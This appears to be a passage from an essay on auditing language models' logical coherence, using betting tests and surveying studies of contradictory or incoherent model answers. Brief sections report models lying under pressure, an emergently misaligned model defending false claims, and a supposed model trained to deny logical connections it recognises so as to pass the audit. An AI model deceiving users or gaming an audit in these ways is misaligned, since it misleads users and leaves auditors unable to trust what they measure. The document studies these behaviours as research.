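The "belief" in this benchmark is still a pattern of assertions, made under less pressure. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) similarly defines a model's "default belief" as what its usual assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. On these definitions, a model that contradicts its belief is contradicting what it asserts in other conditions, which Elga and Rayo might describe as fragmentation. One reason to call this lying is that GPT-4o often admitted to it afterwards. When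 Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked whether its statement had been true, its replies agreed with their labels 84% of the time. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model playing a deceptive character may not intend to deceive anyone, and reports that newer models find most of the benchmark's situations unconvincing.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for belief in a model's internal activity rather than in its answers. They trained simple classifiers (probes) on this activity to tell true statements from false ones, using a scale on which false statements average 0 and true ones 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on examples of historical figures' speech raised the scores of false claims those figures would have believed by only 0.05. Inducing "emergent misalignment", in which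 training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in general, raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged on false claims it had apparently made, the misaligned model defended them 56% of the time, against 14% for the role-playing models. Models can therefore make similar false assertions while in quite different internal states, though Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probes may measure something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

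### An audit that takes no side on belief

An auditor can avoid these disputes by testing the position of someone who relies on the model. A user who believes everything the model tells her, or adopts its numbers as her own credences, is clearly a single believer, and she bears the loss if the answers allow a Dutch book. For the two-author model, the auditor can report that anyone who traded at both of its prices for a bet on the bridge's safety could lose 0.4 whether or not the bridge is safe. This is true whether the model has one belief, two fragments or no beliefs.

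The auditor must then state which answers the test combined and how it elicited them, and should combine only answers that one person or organisation might rely on together. If two strangers get opposite answers about the medicines, each still has a consistent answer to follow, but a hospital that uses the model on every ward would have conflicting answers. The test should include statements the model makes under pressure if users are likely to encounter them, but the report should keep these separate from neutral answers, because a developer would respond differently to lying than to confusion.

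Such an audit can show that a set of assertions is unsafe to rely on, but not that the model is irrational, lied or believes a contradiction. The auditor also can't use Pettigrew's standard as it stands to excuse ignorance, because it depends on which worlds the believer has ruled out. The auditor would need an observable substitute for ruling out a world, such as a conclusion the model has already written in the same session.

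## How an auditor could find out what a model has ruled out

Pettigrew's standard tests an agent against the worlds it has not yet ruled out, but doesn't explain how anyone else could find out which worlds those are. Pettigrew sets aside the "input problem", which is how an agent comes by new information. An auditor has to address this problem because the verdict depends on it. There is no established method for finding out what a language model has ruled out, but the theory suggests a procedure, and researchers have tried several of its parts for other purposes.

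### From recognised connections to losing bets

An auditor can't observe a model ruling out a world, but may be able to observe it recognising a connection between claims. For example, "17 divides 391" and "391 is prime" can't both be true. The procedure treats a model that has recognised this as having ruled out every world in which both are true. An audit then has six steps:

1. Fix one session and one moment in it.
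2. List the claims that the model has asserted by that moment and has not withdrawn.
3. Establish which connections between those claims the model has recognised, using a criterion chosen in advance.
4. Write down every combination of true and false for the listed claims, and delete the combinations that a recognised connection excludes.
5. Run Rothschild's one-way test on the remaining combinations, with the model buying bets on its assertions at the threshold price.
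6. If some set of bets loses in all of them, report the bets, the smallest loss and the connections on which the loss depends.

The timing of a model's assertions matters because changing one's mind is not a contradiction. If a model writes that 391 is prime, tries a few divisors and then corrects itself, it held the two opinions at different times. The auditor needs a rule for these cases, such as treating an assertion as the model's opinion until the model explicitly retracts it.

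The loss in the last step is easy to calculate. Suppose the stakes on the model's assertions add up to S. The model pays tS and gets back the stakes on its true assertions, so in any world it loses the stakes on its false assertions minus (1 − t)S. If m is the smallest total stake on false assertions in any remaining world, the guaranteed loss is

m − (1 − t)·S.

The model fails if some choice of stakes makes this positive.

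### A model that calls 391 prime

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and a model has asserted only that 391 is prime, which is false because 391 = 17 × 23. Two worlds remain, one where 391 is prime and one where it isn't. The model wins its bet in the first, so it passes. It may well be coherent, since it has asserted nothing that conflicts with its mistake.

Now suppose a model asserts both that 391 is prime and that 17 divides 391. A bettor sells it one bet on each claim for a total of 1.8:

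| "391 is prime" | "17 divides 391" | Model's result |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.2 |
| True | False | −0.8 |
| False | True | −0.8 |
| False | False | −1.8 |

If the model hasn't recognised that the claims exclude each other, all four rows remain and it passes. If it has, the auditor deletes the top row. At least one of the two assertions is false in every remaining row, so the model loses at least 0.8 whatever the truth about 391. In the formula, S is 2 and m is 1, so the model would pass only at a threshold of 0.5 or below.

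A third model writes out "391 = 17 × 23" and still concludes that 391 is prime. If the model has recognised that no prime has such a factorisation, a bet on the equation and a bet on "prime" again lose at least 0.8 together. If the auditor also holds that a finished multiplication rules out every world in which the product is not 391, the bet on "prime" loses 0.9 by itself.

That stronger verdict is closer to Pettigrew's account, but it relies too heavily on the written equation. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) report in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that GPT-4 wrongly called 9677 composite and supported this with the equation 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685. It therefore seems safer to treat a written equation as one more assertion, and to delete worlds only on the basis of recognised connections.

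If W contained only worlds that respect arithmetic, all these models would lose 0.9 on the bet that 391 is prime. The procedure distinguishes the model that only has a false belief from those that have also asserted something they recognise as incompatible with that belief.

### Where the connections come from

Researchers first built systems of this kind to repair models' answers. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stored a question-answering model's answers about 85 animals and plants and checked them against 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". A weighted MaxSAT solver then looked for the assignment of true and false that overrode the least total weight of answers and rules, and changed the stored answers to match. An auditor could use the same kind of solver for the betting test by setting each answer's weight to the stake on it and allowing no recognised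 connection to be broken. The smallest total weight of overridden answers is then m.

But BeliefBank's rules came from ConceptNet and WordNet, two databases of everyday facts and word meanings, and nobody asked the model whether it accepted them. A model that had never connected being a dog with having a tail would still count as inconsistent if it said that something was a dog and denied that it had a tail. These rules therefore can't show what the model has ruled out.

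Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models…*, present a later system, ConCoRD, which does not need a prepared list of connections between sentences. It estimates them with a separate model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The paper's opening example is a model that answers that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. ConCoRD can check answers on any subject, but the connections it uses are the second model's judgments, not those of the model that gave the answers.

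*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) came closer to what an audit of personal possibility needs. Its system, REFLEX, asks a model to explain each possible answer to a question, then checks whether the model accepts the explanation and whether it accepts that the explanation implies the answer. It repeats this for each part of the explanation. This produces a "belief graph" of statements and the rules that join them, averaging more than 350 statements per question.

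In one example, the model accepted that heating ice makes it melt and that melting ice results in a puddle, but denied that heating ice will leave a puddle. It also accepted the rule connecting the three. At a threshold of 0.9, one bet on each of its three answers costs 2.7 and returns at most 2, because under that rule the answers can't all be right. The model therefore loses at least 0.7. REFLEX reversed the denial, which gave the right answer.

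Even REFLEX uses some rules that don't come from the model: a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and only one option in a multiple-choice question is correct. An auditor will also need a few basic rules that apply to every model, and should state them before the audit begins.

### Asking the model about a connection

Asking a model whether a conclusion follows gives the most direct evidence of what it recognizes. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) gave models 300 problems in propositional logic and asked for proofs that a program could check. Each step had to name the earlier lines it followed from, five at most. From every proof with a logical error, they took one faulty step and separately asked the model that wrote it whether the step's conclusion followed.

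They did this for nine leading models and 928 faulty steps. The models rejected every step, gave correct counterexamples and mostly rated the question trivial. GPT-5.2, for instance, had inferred A15 from "A16 or A15". When asked about this inference separately, it replied that A16 could be true while A15 was false.

This is strong evidence that the models could see the errors, but weaker evidence that they had ruled anything out while writing the proofs, because they answered the separate question with new reasoning. Some errors may also have been misreadings. Gemini 3.1 inferred A4 from A10 and a premise that did not support the step, but the premise listed just before it would have supported it. If the model mixed up the two labels, it made a clerical error rather than accepting a bad inference.

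Arkoudas and Batzoglou turn their counts into an "epistemic stability index". If x is the share of a model's proofs that clash with its separate judgments, the index is

1 − log(1 + 5x)/log 6.

For GPT-5.2, 58 of 300 proofs clash with its judgments, so x is 19% and the index is 0.62. The paper interprets this index as a nearly 40% chance of a clash, which is about twice the actual share. The logarithm in the index makes small shares look larger. Five of the nine models score below 0.5, although only two have clashes in more than half of their proofs. An auditor would do better to report x itself.

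An auditor who asks a model about connections needs to include some that hold and some that don't, so that the model can't get full marks by always giving the same reply. In a related task, DeepSeek-V3 judged finished proofs and rejected all 247 correct ones. If it had been shown only faulty proofs, it would have seemed to recognise every error.

### Why the session matters

Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime, along with questions about US senators and flight connections. When the models got an answer wrong, they always tried to justify it. In a new session, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false justifications and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models commit to an answer with their first word, usually "yes" or "no", and then write a justification that fits it.

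These models are from 2023, but they illustrate a lasting problem for the procedure. A model can stay coherent within a session by inventing support for its mistakes. The claims "9677 is not prime" and "9677 = 13 × 745" are both false, but they fit together. The auditor finds the contradiction only by adding the new session, in which the model denies that 13 divides 9677.

Asking about a connection in the original session avoids mixing sessions but may change the model's answers. The model in the BeliefBank study said that swallows have gills, then gave the right answer when reminded that a swallow is not a fish. An auditor could avoid changing the original session by copying it up to the chosen moment and asking the copy the question. The question may still prompt the copy to work out something that the original hadn't, so the auditor might ask for an immediate yes or no.

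### Other evidence of recognition

**Visible reasoning** gives the best evidence of when a model ruled something out. If a model writes "17 divides 391, so 391 is not prime" and later in the same session calls 391 prime, it had already made the connection before it contradicted itself. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that partly automates this check. A program translates an agent's written reasoning into facts and rules, and a logic solver checks them for inconsistencies.

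An auditor who translates a model's statements into logical notation can add connections that the model never drew. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates a model's statements that strict deontology, or duty-based ethics, always requires telling the truth, and that Kantian ethics permits a lie in certain cases involving diminished autonomy and a duty to respect dignity. It finds a contradiction between them, but only by assuming that the two ethical theories are equivalent and that a duty to tell the truth forbids lying. The second assumption is hard to dispute, but the first is open to question, and an auditor using Pettigrew's standard would have to find out whether the model accepts it.

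**Easier cases** test whether a model can use a rule as well as state it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But when models had to decide whether something was an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they got a little over a quarter of the questions wrong, compared with the half they would get wrong by guessing. So if a model agrees that a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself, that is poor evidence that it will apply the rule.

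Success on easier cases can mislead too, because a model may remember that 21 is not prime. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a model that classified reviews reliably, but partly by associating actors' names with good or bad verdicts. An auditor could avoid familiar numbers by asking whether a number greater than 7 can be prime if 7 divides it, and whether it must be prime if 7 doesn't. A model that answers both questions correctly for many divisors probably has the rule, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether it applied the rule to 391.

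With **a fixed reasoning budget**, the auditor gives every model the same amount of reasoning and counts the connections each one finds. When Zhang and colleagues told their models to think step by step, errors on the prime numbers fell from more than half to at most a tenth. The same model can therefore recognise a connection on one budget and miss it on another. This method measures what a model could find with a given amount of reasoning, which helps the auditor decide whether it should have thought harder, but not what the model has already found.

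| Evidence | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate question | The model can see the connection | The question may prompt new reasoning |
| Visible reasoning | The model had drawn the connection by then | Some reasoning may not appear in the text |
| Easier cases | The model can use the rule | It may not have applied the rule here |
| Fixed budget | The connection is within reach | The result depends on the budget |

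Visible reasoning is the closest match to Pettigrew's idea, so an auditor could reasonably rely on it when it is available and otherwise question a copy of the session.

### What the Tortoise would tell an auditor

A model's agreement that one claim rules out another is itself a stated belief, which leads to a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. In it, a tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles gets it to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise adds this to its list of premises and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles then asks it to accept that the conclusion follows from the longer list, and the exchange repeats without end.

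The same thing can happen in an audit. Suppose a model asserts "391 is prime", "17 divides 391" and "if 17 divides 391, then 391 is not prime". If the auditor treats the last claim as having no fixed relation to the others, all eight combinations of truth values are possible. All three claims are true in one of them, so the model passes at any threshold. The auditor can ask whether the three claims are incompatible, but a "yes" only adds a fourth claim and raises the number of combinations to sixteen. However many claims the model endorses, one combination makes them all true, and in that combination the model wins every bet.

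At some point, then, recognizing an entailment has to remove possible worlds instead of adding another claim. Pettigrew reaches the same conclusion using the example of a scientist who has to learn what "entails" means. In an audit, the auditor can apply a rule that removes the worlds, even if the model doesn't endorse it.

There is also a compromise. The auditor can fix the meaning of "if … then" for every model but still make the model bet on the connection. The three claims about 391 then have the same structure as the dinner host's three beliefs, since at most two of them can be true. The choice between the two methods can change the verdict:

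| Case | If the connections delete worlds | If the model bets on the connections |
|---|---|---|
| 391, t = 0.9 | Loses at least 0.8 | Loses at least 0.7 |
| 391, t = 0.6 | Loses at least 0.2 | Passes |
| Chain of ten conditionals, t = 0.9 | Loses at least 0.8 | Passes |

In the last row, the model asserts p₀, denies p₁₀ and accepts the ten conditionals between them. If the conditionals rule out worlds, p₀ and the denial of p₁₀ can't both be true, so bets on those two are enough to show incoherence. If the model instead treats the conditionals as bets, it has twelve assertions. Any eleven of them can be true together, so it passes at thresholds up to 11/12 (about 0.917).

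Betting on the connection seems fairer when the connection is uncertain, as with melting ice and puddles. REFLEX does something similar by giving each rule a weight, so its solver can override a doubtful rule. Deleting worlds seems right when the connection is part of what a word means, as with "divides" and "prime".

But deletion also combines connections that the model may never have put together, as with the eight staffing rules. A contradiction that depends on one connection is much easier to notice than one that depends on forty, so the auditor could set a limit in advance on how many connections a losing set of bets may use, or at least report the number.

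### What an auditor can settle in advance

Dogramaci worried that someone judging an agent can excuse any contradiction by supposing that she leaves one more world open. For example, an auditor who liked a model could restore the deleted row for 391 by suggesting that the model uses "prime" in an unusual sense. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the questions, the threshold, the basic rules and the criterion for recognition before seeing any answers. The record then determines which worlds remain, and nobody may add one afterwards.

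The same precaution protects the model from a hostile auditor. Arkoudas and Batzoglou require that the two sets of judgments be chosen independently, because otherwise an auditor could produce any stability score by picking suitable examples. Dragonevskiy registered in advance a level of exploitability below which the project would not be justified, and reported that the models fell below it.

Fixed rules can also stop Carroll's regress by stating when an endorsement deletes worlds, but they can't show that the endorsement reflects anything the model has ruled out. Pettigrew defines ruling out by an agent's cognitive processes, not by its beliefs, let alone its statements. A model might agree that two claims conflict because its training text contains similar sentences, or it might rule out a world without mentioning it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* makes the related point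 that when a model explains a rule correctly and then breaks it, we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the mechanism for applying the rule is missing, unused, misapplied, or overridden. Two auditors who follow the same criterion will agree about which connections count as recognised, but both could be mistaken about the model. They should therefore report that the model's assertions clash given the connections on record.

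### Models that say little or deny the connection

A model can always pass the one-way test by asserting nothing. Measures based on credences have a similar weakness. When Dragonevskiy trained a model to avoid losing bets, some training runs ended with a credence of 0.5 in everything, which is coherent but useless. The auditor can set the list of questions in advance and report how many the model answered, but forcing it to answer them all would produce false assertions where it doesn't know the answer.

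Selective silence is harder to deal with. Suppose a model asserts that 17 divides 391, recognises that this rules out primality, and declines to say whether 391 is prime. It has made no bet that conflicts with its first assertion. Even the two-way test doesn't guarantee a loss, because at a threshold of 0.9 the model's answers fit a credence of exactly 0.9 in both "17 divides 391" and "391 is not prime". The model would fail Easwaran's stricter standard, which requires an agent to believe whatever follows from any single belief. But an auditor would have to apply that standard only to questions the model had considered, or every model would fail for leaving trivial consequences unstated.

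A model could also assert that 391 is prime and that 17 divides it, and then deny that these claims conflict. The model would pass because it has not ruled out any of the table's four rows. The auditor can test the denial with easier cases. If the model says that 21 is not prime because 3 divides it, the model is using the rule it claims not to accept. The auditor could therefore decide in advance that consistent use of a rule counts as recognizing it, even if the model denies accepting the rule.

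This doesn't help with a model that denies the connection in words and also ignores it in every easier case. The model may not know what "prime" means, in which case it should be excused, as it is under Pettigrew's standard. But a developer who rewarded models for passing the audit might also produce a model that behaves this way only when questioned about connections, and the auditor would get the same answers from both.

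The auditor can limit the damage by scoring the answers a second time, using every connection the auditor has worked out, whether or not the model recognises it. The model that denies the connection about 391 passes on the first score and fails on the second. The difference between the scores shows how much incoherence the auditor has excused as ignorance. If that difference grew after a developer started training models to pass the audit, while the models' work on ordinary problems showed no loss of knowledge, the auditor would have good reason to suspect that the models had learned to deny connections they recognised.

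## What measurements of models' incoherence show

Most published studies of models' coherence ask a model for credences and check them against logical relations the researchers fixed in advance, whether or not the model recognises those relations. Few studies test full beliefs, and hardly any ask the model which relations it accepts. We therefore have to judge afterwards whether ignorance of logic could excuse a violation. It helps to know how hard the relation is to see, whether the prompt stated it, and whether the same model can use it elsewhere.

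### Forecasts for a share price

Andrews and Sarkar gave models a stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and asked about the next day's return. The four possible ranges are below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Each question asked about a combination of one or more ranges. Leaving out the combination that must happen and the one that can't gives 2⁴ − 2 = 14 questions. They tested 15 models on 100 stock-days (one stock on one date) and collected 365,100 responses, normally using a separate session for each question.

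In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a share's return being between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to it being between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to it being between −1 and 1. The last number should be the sum of the other two, 0.7833. If the model's probabilities are used as prices, a bettor can buy a third of a unit bet on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a unit bet on the wide range for 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, so the bettor keeps the difference of 0.0111.

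The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Average Brier penalties ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216; answering 0.5 to everything would score 0.25. The more coherent models tended to forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Andrews and Sarkar could distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models by profit, but only 32 by Brier penalty.

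Ignorance of logic is a poor explanation for this incoherence, because the connections only require adding up ranges. Rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. Random variation explains little for GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer in all five repeats 95% of the time. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, that model's exploitability fell almost to zero, so it could evidently use the connections when it saw the questions together. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced exploitability, while pairing events with weaker connections increased it.

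To answer coherently, a model needs only four probabilities, one for each range, which it can add up as required. It doesn't have to work out the other thirteen answers when it is asked one question. Telling the model to start from the observed frequencies and then apply judgment increased incoherence. Perhaps it adjusted each answer separately, which would make the answers incoherent even if the starting numbers were coherent.

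Questions with richer logical links produced larger losses. Adding questions can never lower exploitability, because it gives the bettor more choices. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of equal size, with eight questions each. In a "linked" set, four joint events, such as "share A falls in this range and share B in that one", made up one of the events about share A alone, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. In a "dispersed" set, the joint events belonged to different ranges and did not have to add up this way. Linking raised the bettor's guaranteed profit by 0.0010 for two shares and by 0.0021 for two days.

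Irrelevant remarks could raise a model's incoherence about tenfold. The researchers told GPT-OSS-120B that the user's phone battery was at 70%, or that the user's gut feeling put the probability around 70%. The gut feeling might count as weak evidence, but the same remark accompanied every question, including questions about opposite events. If a model has credences of 0.3 and 0.7 in an event and its complement, and moves each a tenth of the way towards 0.7, its credences become 0.34 and 0.70. These add up to 1.04, so a bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.02 per unit staked.

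Andrews (2026) proposed this way of testing models in *Revealed Rationality*. Its advantage over a list of separate checks is that if the collected answers pass, no other test of those answers could show them to be incoherent. Andrews recommends giving the model one role throughout each batch, and does count different answers to different wordings of the same problem as violations.

### A claim and its denial

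The simplest check needs only the word "not". Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran it on 480 pairs of questions. Each of 160 short texts had three possible labels, such as whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Every prompt stated that exactly one label applied. The researchers then asked separately whether it was true that the label was X and that it was not X. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, with its reasoning mode off. For Qwen they used both the probability of the first token and the probability the model stated:

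| System and elicitation | Average gap between the sum and 1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

"Yes" here means a probability above 0.5. A bettor's guaranteed profit per unit staked is half the gap, so the profit averages 0.147 for Qwen's first tokens.

The model could have misread labels such as "not contradiction", which are a sort of double negative, but leaving them out increased Qwen's first-token gap to 0.385. Replacing "not X" with "either Y or Z" didn't help either. The elicitation method matters more, because the same model leaned towards "no" with one method and towards "yes" with the other. Some of the incoherence therefore comes from how the researchers read the answers.

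These counts come close to a test of full beliefs. If we treat "yes" as an assertion, a model that answers "yes" to both questions fails the one-way test at any threshold above 0.5. The 196 pairs of "no" answers are harder to interpret. They are contradictory if "no" means the claim is false, but not if it only means that the model doesn't believe the claim.

An explicit "unknown" option would make that clearer. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) requires a system that answers "unknown" about a claim to answer "unknown" about its denial too. This requirement is stricter than the one-way test, which lets a model assert a claim and stay undecided about its denial. The paper also distinguishes questions that the premises leave open from those that the premises settle but the model can't or won't answer. An audit that doesn't penalize ignorance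 shouldn't penalize either kind of "unknown".

### Why small errors can add up

Jev shows how a system can do fairly well on denials and worse on other checks. Its three answers about single labels added up to 1.14 on average, although exactly one label applied. A model of human judgment discussed by Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, offers a possible explanation. Suppose an agent estimates a probability θ from N imagined samples and pulls the result towards 0.5 with a strength β. Its average answer is

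(N·θ + β)/(N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Answers to a claim and its denial still add up to 1, because the two errors cancel. But three equally likely labels each get about 0.367, for a total of 1.1.

A stronger pull, with 0.14 instead of 0.1, reproduces Jev's total. It also predicts that Jev will underrate "Y or Z" by 0.047, close to the 0.043 that Li and colleagues measured. Its prediction for "not X" is wrong, since Jev rated that about correctly. Zhu and Griffiths found the general pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, with smaller deviations in the larger models. The explanation assumes that the agent has too few samples, but it doesn't require the agent to be ignorant of logic.

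*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) argues that language models must make logical errors because they assign probabilities to strings of text. If any other string has some probability, the probabilities of a claim and its denial can't add up to 1. That is true of the chance that a model writes each sentence, but it doesn't follow for the model's credences. Comparing "yes" with "no" after a question, as Hofweber and colleagues do, avoids this problem. The paper also argues that errors become certain as a chain of reasoning grows. The probability of a whole text does fall as it gets longer, but the next correct step need not become less likely.

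### Assertions and rules

Asher and Bhar's best example is a single session with Llama 2 7B. The model was instructed to answer "entailment" if a hypothesis could not be false when a premise was true. It wrote that the hypothesis could not be false, then answered "neutral". Both the rule and the model's statement that the hypothesis could not be false were in its context, so the error is hard to excuse as ignorance.

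Kassner and colleagues come closest to a model-relative test of full beliefs, because their REFLEX system queries the model about most of the rules. When the model accepted a rule's premises, it accepted the conclusion 86% to 88% of the time. After a solver changed some answers, that rate rose to about 96%, but the accuracy of the final answers changed by at most one percentage point.

The remaining 12% to 14% are not all clear contradictions. REFLEX gives each rule a confidence score, so the model may only half accept some of the rules it breaks. Some rules are also fallacious, such as one that infers that spiders use trickery to catch prey because some animals do and spiders are animals. A model that accepts this rule and its premises but rejects the conclusion is incoherent, though it would do better to give up the rule. The model dates from 2022, so these rates are weak evidence about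 current models.

### Connections that take more work

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a harder relation. In one problem, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The model sees each source's record and has to work out whether one newspaper, the Gazette, is careful or careless. The correct probabilities satisfy

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

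The first number in each product is the probability that the Gazette is careful or careless, and the second is the probability of closure in that case. The sum of the products is the overall probability of closure. A coherent model may give different numbers, but they must satisfy the same equation. Potash asked for each number in a separate session and measured the gap between the two sides of the equation in log-odds. Near a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

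To separate settled incoherence from sensitivity to wording, Potash asked some questions in three ways. If an item's gaps are 0.3, −0.3 and 0, they average out, whereas gaps of 0.3 every time indicate a lasting conflict. Let r̄ be an item's average gap and σ² the variance due to wording. Averaging three answers still leaves noise with variance σ²/3, so Potash estimates the persistent gap as

√(average of r̄² − σ²/3).

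| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Variation with wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it gives more weight to large conflicts and covers fewer items. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but only Gemini's persistent gap is clearly above zero. Averaging several answers to each question would remove much of GLM's incoherence but little of Gemini's.

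The gaps nearly vanished on simple problems that stated every number. They were largest when the prompt used words such as "usually" and the claim combined several parts, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. A model has to do a fair amount of inference to answer these questions, so unfinished reasoning is a plausible explanation. But longer reasoning on the same question didn't reliably reduce the gap, which somewhat weakens that explanation.

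One of DeepSeek's errors looks more like a slip. It had to calculate what share of batteries would keep their capacity if everyone charged them slowly. It answered 0.6735, the rate among batteries that people had actually charged slowly, but those came disproportionately from the production line that did better with slow charging. Its answers to the component questions combine to give the correct figure, 0.605. It also handled fast charging correctly in the same problem, so it could evidently apply the method.

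Paleka and colleagues ran ten consistency checks on language models' forecasts of real events. They counted a failure when a bettor could guarantee at least as much profit as from credences of 0.5 in a claim and 0.6 in its denial. On questions from prediction markets, the reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of checks on denials, 56% on paraphrases and 27% on pairs of events where one implied the other. Another language model wrote the related questions, including the detailed rules for deciding their outcomes, and a further model call checked them. Some questions may therefore not have been related as intended, though that is unlikely to explain failure rates above half.

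### Small models and a misleading median

Dragonevskiy tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and had decided beforehand to abandon the project if the median exploitability was below 0.05. The medians ranged from 0.000 to 0.024, so by that rule the project should have ended. Dragonevskiy accepted this conclusion for the median but analyzed the results further. A median can be 0 even when many sets of questions are exploitable. For example, if 60% of sets have an exploitability of 0 and the rest have 0.4, the median is 0 and the mean is 0.16.

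The losses were concentrated in denials and changes of format. The median exploitability on denials was 0.472 for the smallest model when it answered "yes" or "no" in Russian, and 0.105 for the 7-billion-parameter model when it answered "true" or "false" in English. Betting on the same claim in both formats earned an average of 0.151 against the smallest model and 0.064 against the largest. A small model may not recognise that a Russian question and an English one mean the same thing, which would be an excuse under Pettigrew's standard.

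The largest model did almost perfectly on capital cities, but its median exploitability was 0.43 on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers. These figures combine denials and paraphrases. For a claim and its denial, 0.43 means that the two credences add up to about 1.86 or 0.14. A model that doesn't know which mountain is higher could honestly and coherently give each claim a credence of 0.5, so ignorance doesn't excuse the incoherence.

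High scores on conditionals are easier to excuse. Dragonevskiy's test treats "if A then B" as true whenever A is false, as in a truth table, but most people would reject "if Paris is in Spain, then Paris is the capital of Norway". Someone with credence 0 in both the conditional and its "if" part has an exploitability of 0.5 on this test, but only because the auditor translated ordinary English too crudely.

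### Which failures ignorance could excuse

| Finding | Could ignorance of logic excuse it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges of returns that don't add up | No | The model adds them correctly when it sees them together |
| "Yes" to a claim and its denial | No | The connection is only the word "not" |
| Llama 2 breaks a rule it has just applied | No | Everything it needs is in one session |
| Gaps on Potash's complex claims | Possibly | The answers need several steps of inference |
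| Conflicts between Russian and English | Possibly | A small model may not see that the questions match |
| High scores on conditionals | Possibly | The auditor's reading of "if" is doubtful |
| "No" to a claim and its denial | Unclear | "No" may not assert the denial, and the elicitation affects it |
| Rules broken in REFLEX | Unclear | The model may only half accept the rules |
| Failures on generated forecasting questions | Unclear | Some questions may not have the intended relation |

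The first group of answers rules out only one explanation. Most of these answers came from separate sessions, so fragmentation or a change of wording may still explain the inconsistency. To classify the unclear cases, researchers could ask each model whether it accepts the connection and allow "unknown" as an answer.

### Coherent answers with little content

A low incoherence score can mean that a model knows the subject, that it is cautious, or that it is dogmatic. A model that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use. It fails the two checks on chains of conditional probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and one on splitting "A or B" into separate cases. The conditional checks were also among the best predictors of accuracy. For the simpler of the two, the correlation between incoherence and the Brier penalty was 0.92 on market questions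 and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the check on denials, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

Dogmatism passes even more easily. A model that is certain of one consistent story has the credences of a single world, so no bettor can guarantee a profit from it even if every detail is false. Dragonevskiy measured confidence as 1 − H(p), where

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

This measure is 0 for a credence of 0.5, about 0.12 for 0.7 and 0.92 for 0.99. The 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 1 on almost everything, including claims about invented people and things, so its low median partly reflects excessive confidence. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was much more confident about real things than invented ones, as it should be.

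### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to avoid losing bets. The model learned true answers to factual questions, with a penalty equal to the profit the best possible bettor could make on denials and changes of format. Median exploitability on denials was 0.003, compared with 0.331 after training on facts alone. But accuracy on new facts was 79% instead of 86%, and some of the four runs collapsed. Probing showed that a model could collapse by giving 0.5 to everything or by becoming confident in answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

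The repair was to add a penalty for inaccuracy. For claims with a known truth value v, the total penalty became

task penalty + 0.3 × (bettor's profit) + 0.5 × (p − v)²,

where p is the model's credence. Claims about invented things had no accuracy penalty, since 0.5 is a reasonable answer to them. Eight of ten runs now met the standard for stability, and one of the other two missed it only narrowly. Dragonevskiy also trained a version without the bettor, to see which term was responsible:

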